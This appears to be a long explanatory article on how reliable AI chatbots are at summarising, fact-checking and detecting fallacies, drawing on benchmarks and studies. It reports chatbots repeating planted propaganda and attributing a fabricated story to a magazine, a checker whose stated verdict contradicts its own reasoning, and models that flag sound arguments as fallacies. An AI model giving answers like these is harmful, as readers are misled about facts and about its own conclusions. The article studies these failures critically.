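Human summaries can also distort a text. Peters and Chin-Yee cite earlier studies in which scientists and science reporters often overgeneralised, and 108 of the 200 abstracts they collected contained a generalised conclusion, whether or not it was justified. The human writers who did better than the models were experts writing for other experts. Press officers have more reason to exaggerate, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't compare the models with them. A reader who would otherwise rely on a press release may lose nothing by using an AI summary.

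A summary works well for helping a doctor decide what to read. If it makes a dull paper sound important, she will find out within a few minutes of opening the paper. But she will probably never know if she skipped an important paper because the summary made it sound dull, so she should at least look at the abstract herself when missing something would have serious consequences.

It also works for finding a single fact, if the fact is simple and stable. Not counting sourcing problems, the broadcasters found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. The death toll of the Myanmar earthquake is also a single number, but it had kept changing, and 47% of answers about it had significant issues. A reader who already has the text can ask for the exact sentence that states the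 fact, but she needs to search the text for it, because 12% of answers with direct quotes had significant problems with those quotes.

A summary is a weak substitute for the text when you want to learn a subject. Melumad and Yun consider models less useful than web search for learning how to do something. Someone who wants to grow vegetables or read a balance sheet probably has to work through several sources, though a summary can help her choose them.

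A summary is least suitable for judging an argument, because the verdict often depends on details that summaries drop. A critic who had read only LLaMA's account of the dulaglutide trial might object that a single trial can't prove a drug safe. That would be a fair objection to the summary but not to the trial's conclusion, which didn't mention safety. A summary can also hide a real flaw. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* found that models were poor at noticing contradictions within a paper, and a model that misses a contradiction can easily produce a summary that seems consistent. Errors in summaries can hurt authors too. In the BBC's research, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors.

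## How reliable are its fact-checks?

A bad fact-check is harder to catch than a bad summary. A reader can check a summary against the text, but she can't recognize a wrong verdict without knowing whether the claim is true, which is what she asked the agent to find out. The verdict depends on what the model learned in training, which sources it retrieves and how it interprets the claim, and a failure in any one of these can make it wrong.

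### What the model remembers

Current models can judge many claims from memory. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 real-world claims sampled from AVeriTeC, a collection drawn from fact-checking organisations. Without evidence or search, it labelled 81.0% correctly. AVeriTeC dates from 2023, so the model had probably read about some of these claims in training, and perhaps read the fact-checks too.

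A model's memory doesn't cover events after its training. Digital Today describes a test in which several models had to judge whether Volodymyr Zelensky was a nominee for the Nobel Peace Prize in 2026. Without search, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro rejected the claim. Gemini 3 Pro with search and Perplexity's Sonar Pro correctly judged it true. A model that can't look something up should answer that it can't tell, but the two without search apparently treated having no memory of the nomination as evidence against it.

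Some new claims, though, can be checked with old information. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined claims from fact-checks published after the tested models' training ended. Some concerned historical events or established policies, and others could be settled by combining facts the models already had. A good score on "recent claims" may therefore be a poor predictor of how well a model handles this morning's news.

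### What the search brings back

Search fills gaps in the model's memory, but the verdict then depends on what the search returns. Usmanova and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 again on the same claims with the same prompt, changing only the evidence. They also tried it on 55 climate claims from social media.

| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | General claims (63) | Climate claims (55) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% correct | 69.1% correct |
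| Passages found by word matching | 38.1% correct | 60.0% correct |
| Passages chosen by human annotators | 87.3% correct | 70.9% correct |

Fact-checking with bad evidence was worse than fact-checking with none. One of the paper's examples, from another system, suggests why. That system was checking a correct claim that a vaccine candidate had reduced symptomatic COVID-19 by 90%. The search returned a passage about a different arm of the trial, where the figure was 70%, and the system labelled the claim refuted.

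The 38.1% is not an estimate of how a commercial chatbot performs, because word matching is much cruder than a modern search engine and the test covered only 63 claims. The benchmark also counted it as an error when the model answered that the passages weren't sufficient but the human label was true or false, though that answer may have been sensible. Letting the model request a second search raised its accuracy on the general claims to 47.6%, still far below its accuracy from memory.

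Even a good search engine can only return what people have published, which may be false. In June 2025 a false story spread that flight data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. Six days after the claim first appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked 11 chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact. The X accounts of Grok and Perplexity also confirmed it, and Perplexity's cited "multiple credible reports". Ten websites that copy one mistaken post still amount to only one source, but a checker has to trace the copies back to notice this. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard found that the rate at which chatbots spread false claims doubled in the year after August 2024, during which AI companies added web search and had their models decline fewer questions.

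### How it reads the claim and the evidence

Many claims have more than one reading. An author who writes "rents in the city have doubled" may mean since 2010 or since 2020, and new leases or all leases. A checker that picks one reading without saying so can refute something the author never meant. Even when the wording is precise, the verdict can depend on the date. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) gives the example of a claim that Alice is the CEO of Company X, which may be true in January 2025 and false by the time somebody checks it. Its benchmark therefore gives every claim a reference date, and also takes into account the question the claim was answering.

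A checker can also find the right evidence and misuse it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tracks the evidence through each step of an automated fact-checker. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The search found a sentence that contradicted this, and the model correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but it then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported the claim, a safety rule changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

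When the program searched only a small store of relevant passages, it wrongly answered "not enough information" on 34 claims, and in 33 of those cases the model had been given the complete evidence. When it searched the full collections of sources, its accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower. Pavlíček and colleagues also found that repeating the same request could produce a different verdict. Their main tests used a model with 9 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, so the error rates don't carry over to those chatbots. But when they gave fixed sets of evidence to ten models from eight families, the others also abstained or contradicted themselves.

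Larger models do well at spotting a citation that has nothing to do with the statement it is meant to support. They are less good when the source is on the right topic but doesn't quite support the statement. These are some of the results in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026):

| Model | Obvious mismatches caught | Subtle mismatches caught | Good citations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7% | 64.0% | 14.6% |
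| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.4% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.6% | 82.7% | 11.9% |

Letting GPT-5.4 reason before answering helped a lot without increasing false alarms. Opus 4.6 raised the fewest false alarms but missed almost half of the subtle mismatches.

### The NPR and NewsGuard test

These experiments test the parts of a checker separately. For a reader, it matters more how well the finished products handle claims that somebody wants her to believe. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test of this by NewsGuard and NPR, the American public broadcaster.

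NewsGuard and NPR began with 15 false narratives that China, Iran, Russia or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each narrative they wrote one neutral question, such as "did this happen?", and one that assumed the falsehood was true, such as "why did this happen?". In mid-July 2026 NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR entered the same questions into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex. It also collected the AI summaries above the results on all but Yandex, which rarely produced one.

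NPR counted an answer as a debunk if it opened with a correct answer or a challenge to the false premise, analysed the premise or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that met none of these conditions was a complete fail, and one that met only some was muddled. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time, which would be roughly 135 of their 180 answers.

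The AI summaries debunked the narratives in most cases, but less often than the chatbots did. Google's summaries did so most of the time and Bing's less than half the time, with DuckDuckGo's in between. Google showed a summary for all but three questions, while Bing showed one for fewer than half.

Ordinary search results don't state a conclusion, so NPR compared them with the AI tools only on complete failures. A page of results failed if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than search engines, and AI summaries failed more often. A page passed if it had one good link, even if several bad ones appeared above it, so the test may understate the chatbots' advantage over search engines in practice.

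One of the leading questions was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had actually shelled. All six chatbots and Google's summary corrected the premise. Meta AI did much worse when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France in 2025 had stayed there illegally. It attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The story came from a video impersonating the magazine, spread by pro-Russian websites and Russian state media. Meta AI mentioned finding no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end, so someone who read only the first few lines would have believed the story.

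Poor sources seem to explain some of the failures. Claude's unsuccessful answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Readers can't always catch such errors by checking the citations, which may not cover everything in an answer. NPR also cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis, in which the cited sources failed to support about one in nine individual claims in Google's AI summaries. Most of those claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated.

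Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that few people ask questions like these. The second point is fair. A more serious limitation is that every narrative in the test was false, so a chatbot that denied everything would have scored 100%. The test therefore measured how well the chatbots reject falsehoods, but not how often they also reject truths. It also used only fifteen narratives, all in English, which is too few to rank the products with much confidence.

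Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert whom NPR interviewed, suggests asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again after its first answer. He finds the second answer is usually better.

### Grok and Perplexity on X

On X, users ask about whatever they doubt, so the claims are more varied and many are true. *@Grok Is This True?* compared the verdicts of Grok and Perplexity's bot on posts that both had rated in 2025. The two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts, flatly contradicted each other on 13.6%, and differed less sharply on the remaining third.

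Agreement looks much higher when only clear verdicts count. In early 2026, a Perplexity model confirmed 80% to 84% of Grok's clear verdicts, counting only those it could resolve. Wack and Warren also had the model judge a sample of claims that Grok had given mixed verdicts, and it rated 100 of the 167 it could resolve as accurate. Grok may have hedged unnecessarily on some of these claims, or the Perplexity model may have rated claims accurate too readily.

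Two bots can also agree on an error, so Renault and colleagues hired professional fact-checkers to rate a sample of posts. They have revised the results since:

| Version of the study | Posts | Grok and a fact-checker agree | Two fact-checkers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 100 | 54.5% | 64.0% |
| September 2026, as Wack and Warren report it | 188 | 57.9% | 59.3% |

In the February version, Perplexity's bot agreed with the fact-checkers 57.7% of the time. Both it and the Grok bot agreed with the fact-checkers significantly less than the fact-checkers agreed with each other. In the September version, Grok-3 agreed with the fact-checkers almost as much as they agreed with each other. The change may be due to the larger sample or to the version of Grok tested. In February, the versions of Grok that programmers reach through its API (the interface for software) had already agreed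 with the fact-checkers more than the public bot did.

The similar disagreement rates don't show that Grok is as accurate as a professional. Two fact-checkers might disagree mainly about borderline posts, while Grok's disagreements with them included plain errors, and the percentages don't distinguish between the two. The figures also don't mean that over 40% of Grok's verdicts are wrong, because the professionals contradicted each other about as often. Imperfect verdicts can still be useful. In an experiment reported in *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims more accurately with an AI fact-checker's help.

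### Scores on larger sets of claims

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFC*, tested systems that search the open web on six sets of claims, including scientific, numerical and recent ones. The best was a small model that the researchers had trained to decide when to search, which page to open and when to stop. It averaged 70.4% accuracy. For this model and the others that shared its search tools, the test blocked professional fact-checking sites and any page published after the claim. That makes the test harder than a real check, where later reporting often settles the matter.

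Political claims are harder still, at least if the checker has to reproduce a fact-checker's exact rating. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated over 18 years. Each model had to pick one of six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The paper itself, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026), concludes that reasoning and web search are not enough for this task and that the models need curated evidence. But answering "False" where PolitiFact chose "Pants on Fire" is an error that hardly matters to a reader.

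In *Beyond Benchmarks*, the fact-checking company Lenz had five models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, rate 1,000 claims from its users on a five-point scale from true to false. Their ratings differed on 63% of the claims. The same caution applies to this figure, because requiring five models to match on a five-point scale is demanding. Lenz is also clear that it measured disagreement rather than accuracy, since nobody had established the right answers.

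### Why fact-checkers are an imperfect yardstick

Most of these scores measure agreement with people, and even experts often disagree about facts. In *NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI news reporting, agreement between expert evaluators verifying claims was 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge tended to reject claims that the experts had accepted. A fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these cases and found that in 60% of them, the AI judge was correct or the claim was ambiguous and had a real problem. For example, one answer stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained.

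Usmanova and colleagues found similar problems in the labels of older benchmarks. They had two Claude models review 40 apparent errors by fact-checking systems, and both attributed 38% of them to a wrong or debatable label. Human reviewers would have been more convincing, but the paper's advice to ignore differences of less than about five points between systems seems sound.

Fact-checkers also choose what to check. They prefer claims that have spread widely and that the available evidence can settle, and they rarely publish a "true" verdict. Wack and Warren counted only 8% across 39 organisations. The outlier was Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or no, and 73.7% of its checks in the count came out true. A checker that never called anything true would lose little accuracy on a collection with so few true claims, but it would be useless on X, where Grok judges about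 half of the doubted posts true.

When a chatbot agrees with professional fact-checkers, it may be copying them. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about claims it was about to check itself, and found errors on breaking news. Once its articles were online, Grok and one Gemini model gave correct answers on two of the subjects by referring to those articles. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had tested its model through the API rather than the ordinary ChatGPT app. Users would want a chatbot to copy a good fact-check, but this means chatbots are probably less accurate on claims that no professional will check, such as those in a local newspaper or a colleague's report, than on famous ones.

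### Contested, very recent and predictive claims

When good sources disagree, a fact-check should say so, but automated fact-checkers have been very bad at this. Usmanova and colleagues tested systems on claims whose correct label was "conflicting evidence", using a measure that combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. None scored above 0.22, and several scored 0. These systems used older models than Opus 4.8, and the low scores are partly due to the label, which covers both evidence that points in two directions and authors who pick only the evidence that suits them. Models also give verdicts where nobody knows the answer. In an earlier version of Lenz's study, two models rated the claim that extraterrestrial life exists somewhere in the universe as misleading, and three rated it false. The discussion thread about that version, *Five frontier LLMs disagree on 67% of 1k real-world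 fact-check claims*, points out that the models weren't given the option to answer that nobody can tell. A reader can include that option in her request and ask for the best source on each side.

The evidence needed to check a very recent claim may not exist yet. Half of Grok's answers in Wack and Warren's data appeared within 59 seconds of the question. For posts that eventually displayed a community note, the median note came 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok. Volunteers are slower than a bot, but some of those hours are spent waiting for facts. Wars are especially difficult because fabricated footage circulates before any reporter has reached the scene. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that Grok missed some manipulated material during the 2026 war in Iran, but that in other cases it was right and cited professional fact-checkers. So it is worth asking again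 a day later, in a new conversation, before repeating a claim about a very recent event.

A checker can't look up whether a prediction will come true. If an article states that most European countries will ban phones in schools by 2030, the checker can find out how many have a ban now and which parliaments are debating one. It can also confirm that a forecast the author cites exists. A verdict of "false" could mean "unlikely" at most, and a probability would express that better. The usual benchmark labels (supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, not enough information) don't cover predictions, so the accuracy figures above don't show how well a checker handles them.

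### Accurate claims in a misleading text

Suppose a checker avoids all these errors, and the writer corrects the one factual mistake it found in the phone-ban paragraph. Every statement that a search can confirm is now correct. The paragraph never says that the ban raised the scores, but readers will still wrongly conclude that it did, because the paragraph leaves out the new test and the neighbouring town.

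Of the posts that Grok had judged true, 1.6% displayed a community note calling them misleading. Wack and Warren used a model to sort those notes by type of objection. In 37.4% of the notes, the post's central claim was not in dispute, and the objection was to framing, missing context, outdated information or a side detail.

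## Can it tell a fallacy from a sound argument?

To assess an argument, a checker has to judge whether the premises, if true, would support the conclusion. It can't look this up as it would a date or a percentage. Logic textbooks list dozens of fallacies, but most of the patterns they list also occur in good arguments, so a checker can't reliably identify bad arguments just by comparing a text with the list.

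### Formal and informal fallacies

A formal fallacy shows in the form of the argument, whatever the subject. The standard example is affirming the consequent:

> If it rained, the street is wet. The street is wet. Therefore, it rained.

With letters in place of the sentences, this becomes "If A, then B. B. Therefore, A." Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false, for instance if a fire engine has just hosed down the street. The argument is therefore invalid, meaning its premises don't guarantee its conclusion. A program can detect this from the argument's form, without any information about rain.

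Whether an argument is an informal fallacy depends on its content and context. The same sentence, "Dr Khan says the drug is safe, so it probably is", is a good argument if Dr Khan ran the trials and a poor one if her doctorate is in music.

An argument that looks like a formal fallacy can still be reasonable. Someone who steps outside, sees a wet street and concludes that it probably rained is choosing the most likely explanation. *The Fallacy Fallacy*, an essay by the philosopher Maarten Boudry in the magazine *Persuasion*, points out that people would have no causal knowledge without inferences like this. The inference is a fallacy only if the person means that the wet street proves it rained, and people seldom make clear whether they mean that.

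### Good and bad arguments with the same pattern

*The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious* (Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci, 2015) collects cases where a supposed fallacy is good reasoning. A lawyer may attack a witness's honesty by showing that the witness shares an interest with the defendant, and someone who feels sick after eating a mushroom has reason to blame it. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) contrasts an argument that cites a climatologist with the same argument citing a talk-show host. The table gives these cases in more detail and adds an invented slippery-slope example.

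| Pattern | Reasonable | Weak | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the person | The witness is the defendant's business partner, so treat his alibi with caution. | The witness has been divorced twice, so treat his alibi with caution. | Whether the fact bears on his honesty in this case |
| Appeal to an expert | A climatologist says the seas are warming, so they probably are. | A talk-show host says the seas are warming, so they probably are. | Whether the person knows the field |
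| Slippery slope | If the council lets one café put tables outside, others will follow, because its rules require equal treatment. | If the council lets one café put tables outside, soon nobody will be able to walk through town. | Whether something drives each step to the next |
| After it, so because of it | I felt sick half an hour after eating wild mushrooms, so they were probably the cause. | My cold went away three days after I took a homeopathic pill, so the pill probably cured it. | Whether there is a plausible mechanism, and how likely the effect was anyway |

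The weak arguments can still have true conclusions, as the talk-show host's does, and the reasonable ones can become weak if the facts change. For example, if the person who ate the mushrooms is on a plane and often gets airsick, the mushrooms are less likely to be the cause.

Strength is also a matter of degree. Boudry and colleagues compare two arguments from missing evidence. A sceptic doubts recovered memories of satanic cults that killed babies, because nobody has found any material traces of them. A creationist doubts evolution because of gaps in the fossil record. Both argue that a hypothesis H is probably false because the expected evidence hasn't turned up. Bayes' rule shows how much that should count:

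P(H | nothing found) = P(H) × P(nothing found | H) / [P(H) × P(nothing found | H) + P(not H) × P(nothing found | not H)]

To compare the arguments alone, suppose each hypothesis starts at 50%, and that nobody would find any evidence for it if it were false. Murdered babies would almost certainly leave traces, so say the chance of finding none is 5% if the cults were real. The probability that they were real then falls from 50% to about 5%. Fossils form rarely, so say the chance that a given intermediate form is missing is 95% even if evolution is true. The probability that evolution is true then falls from 50% to about 49%. The numbers are invented, but they show that arguments with the same pattern can range from strong to nearly worthless.

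### The dilemma about definitions

Boudry and colleagues turn these examples into a general objection, which they call the Fallacy Fork. If a fallacy is defined strictly, it is clearly an error, but hardly anyone commits it. The strict version of "after it, so because of it", for example, is concluding that A caused B merely because B came later. In a looser version, people infer a probable cause from the order of events and a plausible mechanism. Many real arguments fit that definition, but so does the reasonable inference about the mushrooms, so the label no longer separates bad arguments from good ones.

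In *Why Fallacies Don't Exist (except in textbooks)*, Boudry (2026) recalls asking his students to find fallacies in newspaper articles and political debates. They began to see fallacies everywhere, but most of their examples didn't survive closer scrutiny. When he tried the exercise himself, he mostly found nothing. A checker told to list the fallacies in an article gets the same assignment and, unsurprisingly, RoastMyPost's fallacy check was overzealous.

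Boudry (2017) reports in *Escaping The Fallacy Fork?* that several critics offered the straw man (attacking a distorted version of an opponent's view) and circular reasoning as counterexamples, since both are easy to define and, they argued, common in real life. The 2015 paper had already cited work arguing that simplifying an opponent's view can be a fair way to focus a discussion. Still, a checker that has the opponent's text can establish whether the author misreported it, which is often what the reader wants to know.

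The claim that clear fallacies are rare is also based on examples and experience rather than a count. One commenter on the Persuasion essay objects that health and social-science reporting constantly infers cause from correlation. For example, studies find that children of parents with a certain style are better adjusted, and readers infer that the style caused it. Perhaps well-adjusted children are easier to raise that way. Boudry could reply that this is a weak argument and not a fallacy, but a reader deciding whether to change how she raises her children needs to know about the weakness either way. The dilemma is a good reason to distrust fallacy labels, but arguments still need criticism.

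### Critical questions

The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued more than sixty argument schemes, which are common patterns of everyday inference. Each scheme comes with critical questions for testing arguments of that pattern. For an appeal to an expert, Singh and colleagues list whether the person is a genuine expert, whether the expertise is in the relevant field, and whether the person is speaking within it. The climatologist passes, but the talk-show host fails the first question. On this view, appealing to an expert is an acceptable pattern of argument, and a particular appeal is fallacious when it fails one of the questions.

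Boudry and colleagues find this unhelpful. After discussing causal arguments at length, Walton concludes that the error is to leap too quickly to a cause without considering other factors, which they think leaves almost everything still to be worked out. They have a point, because a checker can learn from a critical question what to find out but not how good the answer has to be. Critical questions are still useful, because they turn a vague suspicion into something to search for. Boudry's own advice about experts is to ask whether they know the field, what their track record is, whether they have incentives to lie and whether others trust them. Those are critical questions too, so the two sides disagree less about how to examine an argument than about whether to call bad arguments fallacies.

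Singh and colleagues ran a small test of the questions. They had a model write sound arguments that matched known fallacies in pattern and topic but answered the critical question, and a second model removed the failures. Three volunteers, who could see the scheme and its question, then judged 72 of the remaining arguments and accepted 67 by majority vote. Between them, the volunteers also had 24 chances to spot a planted fallacy, and did so 20 times. They accepted all of the model's arguments for six of the eight patterns, but only 78% for appeals to authority and 67% for generalisations from a sample. This suggests that the questions work less well where the answer is a matter of degree, such as whether a sample is large enough.

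These were short arguments written to contain the answer, but a real article often doesn't say what its expert's field is. Walton's schemes also match only a limited number of fallacies, and not one to one, as *Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, 2026) points out.

### How well models detect fallacies

Tests of fallacy-finding use two tasks. In classification, the model is told that an argument is fallacious and has to name the fallacy. In detection, it has to decide whether there is a fallacy, which is what someone who pastes in an article needs. A detection test shows whether the model can tell fallacies from sound arguments only if it includes sound arguments that look like fallacies.

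Touché, a yearly competition for argument-analysis software, used Reddit comments to test whether systems can tell fallacies from sound arguments. According to Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), the organisers chose each sound argument because its reasoning resembles a particular fallacy. They scored systems by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each category and averages the results, with 1 as a perfect score. The best system scored 0.807 at detecting fallacies, and another system scored 0.859 at naming the fallacy when told there was one (Touché, 2026). The detection winner flagged 78% of the fallacious arguments and 17% of the sound ones. The organisers' baseline, a language model, flagged 77% of both, which is no better than chance.

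About half of the arguments in the test were fallacious. Where fallacies are rarer, the same 17% false-positive rate makes a larger share of the flags wrong. Suppose an article contains 40 arguments that look like fallacies, but only 4 of them are. A system with the winner's rates would flag about 3 of those 4 and about 6 of the 36 sound ones, so two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

Touché's much higher scores on "enhanced" comments are misleading, because the organisers had rewritten these comments with knowledge of the right answers. The top scores on them were 0.957 for detection and 0.991 for naming. In the original version of the example entry, someone calls the Honda brand overrated because their own old Honda and a friend's both broke down. The enhanced version adds that two cars are all the proof anyone needs and that every Honda ever made is the same. A simple program that only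 weighs which words appear scored 0.884 at detection on the enhanced texts, higher than the best system's score on the originals. In effect, the rewriting turned casual arguments into easily found textbook fallacies of the kind Boudry says nobody commits.

In August 2026, Singh and colleagues gave their purpose-built sound arguments to three language models and compared the results with those for ordinary comments labelled as free of fallacies in CoCoLoFa, a 2024 benchmark. Each model had to pick one of eight fallacies or "none". Every fallacy a model picked counts as a false positive, though the volunteers' verdicts suggest that a few of these picks were right.

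| Model | Ordinary comments flagged | Sound arguments built like fallacies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

To test what the models were reacting to, Singh and colleagues also generated arguments on the same topics with a different pattern. If the original fallacy was a slippery slope, for example, the new argument might appeal to an expert. The models labelled fewer than 1% of these as the original fallacy, but at least 70% as the fallacy that matches the new pattern. Volunteers judged only about 78% of a sample of these arguments to be valid, so some of the flags were correct. But the models clearly recognised the pattern and often treated it as a fault in itself.

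The wording of the request matters a lot. When asked only whether the argument commits a fallacy, yes or no, all three models flagged the purpose-built arguments less often than the ordinary comments. The difference was 8 percentage points for Sonnet 5 and 33 for Haiku 4.5. A likely reason is that many ordinary comments are bare opinions or poor arguments that a model can fault with a yes but can't match to any of the eight fallacy names. At least some of the extra flags on sound arguments therefore come from giving the model a list of names. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, and reasoning may well help, as it did when GPT-5.4 judged citations.

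*Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Singh, 2026) reports that two Llama models had false-positive rates of 54% to 74% with simple prompts like those an ordinary person might write. With carefully optimised prompts, they did well, with F1 scores of 90% to 94%. These are old models, but few readers will optimise a prompt before asking about an article.

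### How well models name fallacies

Most other recent tests measure how well models name the type of fallacy. Papadopulos and colleagues used LOGIC, a 2022 collection of 2,449 examples from educational websites, all of them fallacious. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, had to choose among 13 types. Given only the names of the types, they were right 56% to 63% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini achieved the best result, 74.2%, after receiving worked examples and descriptions of typical patterns.

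The models were best at identifying circular reasoning, which supports the critics who call it a clear-cut fallacy. They did much worse on fallacies that depend more on meaning and context, and GPT-4.1-mini never identified equivocation, the use of one word in two senses.

Naming the wrong fallacy doesn't always matter, though. In one LOGIC example, a doctor defends a drug by saying that it has been standard practice in his department for years and the staff are satisfied with the results. The official label is "irrelevant authority", while o4-mini's first choice was an appeal to popularity. A reader would learn much the same from either label, namely that the doctor hasn't shown that patients do better with the drug than without it.

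In *Follow My Lead*, Wang, Bansal and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose among 232 fallacies, a task on which the best model in earlier work averaged about 34%. Breaking each fallacy's definition into simple yes-or-no questions improved Claude Sonnet 4's performance by 20.7% but ChatGPT-4o's by only 3.4%. The questions resemble Walton's, but they only identify which fallacy an argument commits. Every test item was an example of a fallacy, so the study did not test whether models can tell a fallacy from a sound argument.

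Formal verification doesn't remove the difficulty either. In *ForEx* (2026), 15 models had to write out their reasoning about climate-related fallacies in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Nearly 98% of the best model's answers came with reasoning that passed the check, but that figure includes answers that didn't match the human label. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the assumptions the model wrote down, but not that the text's author made those assumptions. *ForEx* also suggests that single sentences may lack the context needed to detect a fallacy reliably.

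The older benchmarks already lacked sound arguments. Singh and colleagues had two people inspect samples of the "no fallacy" category in four of them, and found that only 3 of 183 items were sound arguments built like one of the fallacies they were tracking, and that many weren't arguments at all.

| Test | Does it contain sound arguments that resemble fallacies? |
|---|---|
| Touché, 2026 | Yes, about half of the test set |
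| Singh and colleagues' set, 2026 | Yes, written for the purpose |
| *Follow My Lead*, 2025 | No, every item is a fallacy |
| CoCoLoFa, 2024 | Very few: 1 of 30 "no fallacy" items inspected |
| MAFALDA, 2024 | Very few: 1 of 63 |
| LOGIC, 2022 | No, every item is a fallacy |

A low false-positive rate on CoCoLoFa or MAFALDA is therefore weak evidence of how a checker will treat a legitimate appeal to an expert. *Overview of MM-ArgFallacy2025 on Multimodal Argumentative Fallacy Detection and Classification* (Mancini, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2025) does at least separate detecting fallacies from naming them, with 18,925 items from American presidential debates for detection and 3,388 for naming.

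### How well people do

People find this hard too. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) took 200 fallacious arguments from the LOGIC dataset and had language models write 800 versions with more emotional wording. Three native English speakers with higher education labelled each argument as one of five fallacies or "none". Their combined answers scored 0.563 on macro F1 for the originals and about 0.48 for the emotional versions, a relative drop of 14.5%.

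Loaded words reduced participants' ability to name fallacies more than vivid images did. A typical change turned a plain statement that being overweight shortens lives into one about a "heartbreakingly" shortened lifespan. Participants who felt fear or sadness did worse at naming fallacies than those who felt enjoyment. But the emotional versions were only slightly more convincing than the originals, so people who fail to name a fallacy aren't necessarily persuaded by it. Some of the drop in performance may come from changes to the arguments, because in a preliminary check the rewriting had altered the reasoning in about one case in nine.

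People saw some fallacy in about 91% of the original arguments and 86% of the emotional versions. Every argument was fallacious, so someone who flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the study doesn't measure how often people reject sound arguments. Most tests of models have the same gap. Chen and colleagues found only one earlier human evaluation on such a benchmark, MAFALDA's, which used 20 samples. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether a current model is better or worse than an educated reader at telling fallacies from sound arguments.

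### What it takes to find a fault

Asking what a checker would need to know to find the fault in an argument is more useful than asking it to name the fallacy. In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone arguing that a politician is unfit for office because his friend was involved in scandals. They split this into the claim (he is unfit), the grounds (the friend's scandals) and the warrant, an unstated premise that links the two (a friend's scandals reflect on the candidate). The fault is in the warrant. Whether the warrant holds depends on facts such as whether the two men did business together.

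| What the checker needs | Faults it can then find |
|---|---|
| The text alone | Contradictions, invalid steps, words that change meaning |
| Outside knowledge | False premises, misused sources, experts from the wrong field |
| Knowledge of what the author left out | Selective evidence, ignored alternative explanations |

Some faults can be found from the text alone. "A theory is just a guess, and evolution is a theory, so evolution is just a guess" uses "theory" in two senses. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), a benchmark of how well models resist being persuaded by fallacies, defines equivocation this way. These faults can still be hard to find, as GPT-4.1-mini's failure with equivocation shows. Contradictions can also be pages apart, and models have been poor at noticing them within scientific papers. But a more capable model can be better at finding such faults without any new information.

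Even a better model may need to search to catch a false premise or a misused source. These errors give it something definite to look up, such as an expert's field or the page the author cites. The fallacy benchmarks barely test this skill, because the model only has to label a short argument, and it has to guess if it has no information about the expert.

Selective evidence is harder to detect because the text gives no hint of what to look for. For example, nothing in the text about Lindmoor points to Eastbeck, a nearby town where scores rose without a phone ban. Critical questions are most valuable here, because asking what else could explain the rise in Lindmoor can prompt a search for evidence the text leaves out.

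When an AI checker reports "I found no contrary evidence", it is arguing from a lack of evidence. That argument is strong if contrary evidence would be easy to find, but very weak if it would be in an unpublished report. Few readers can tell which case applies unless the checker says where it looked.

### A bad argument can have a true conclusion

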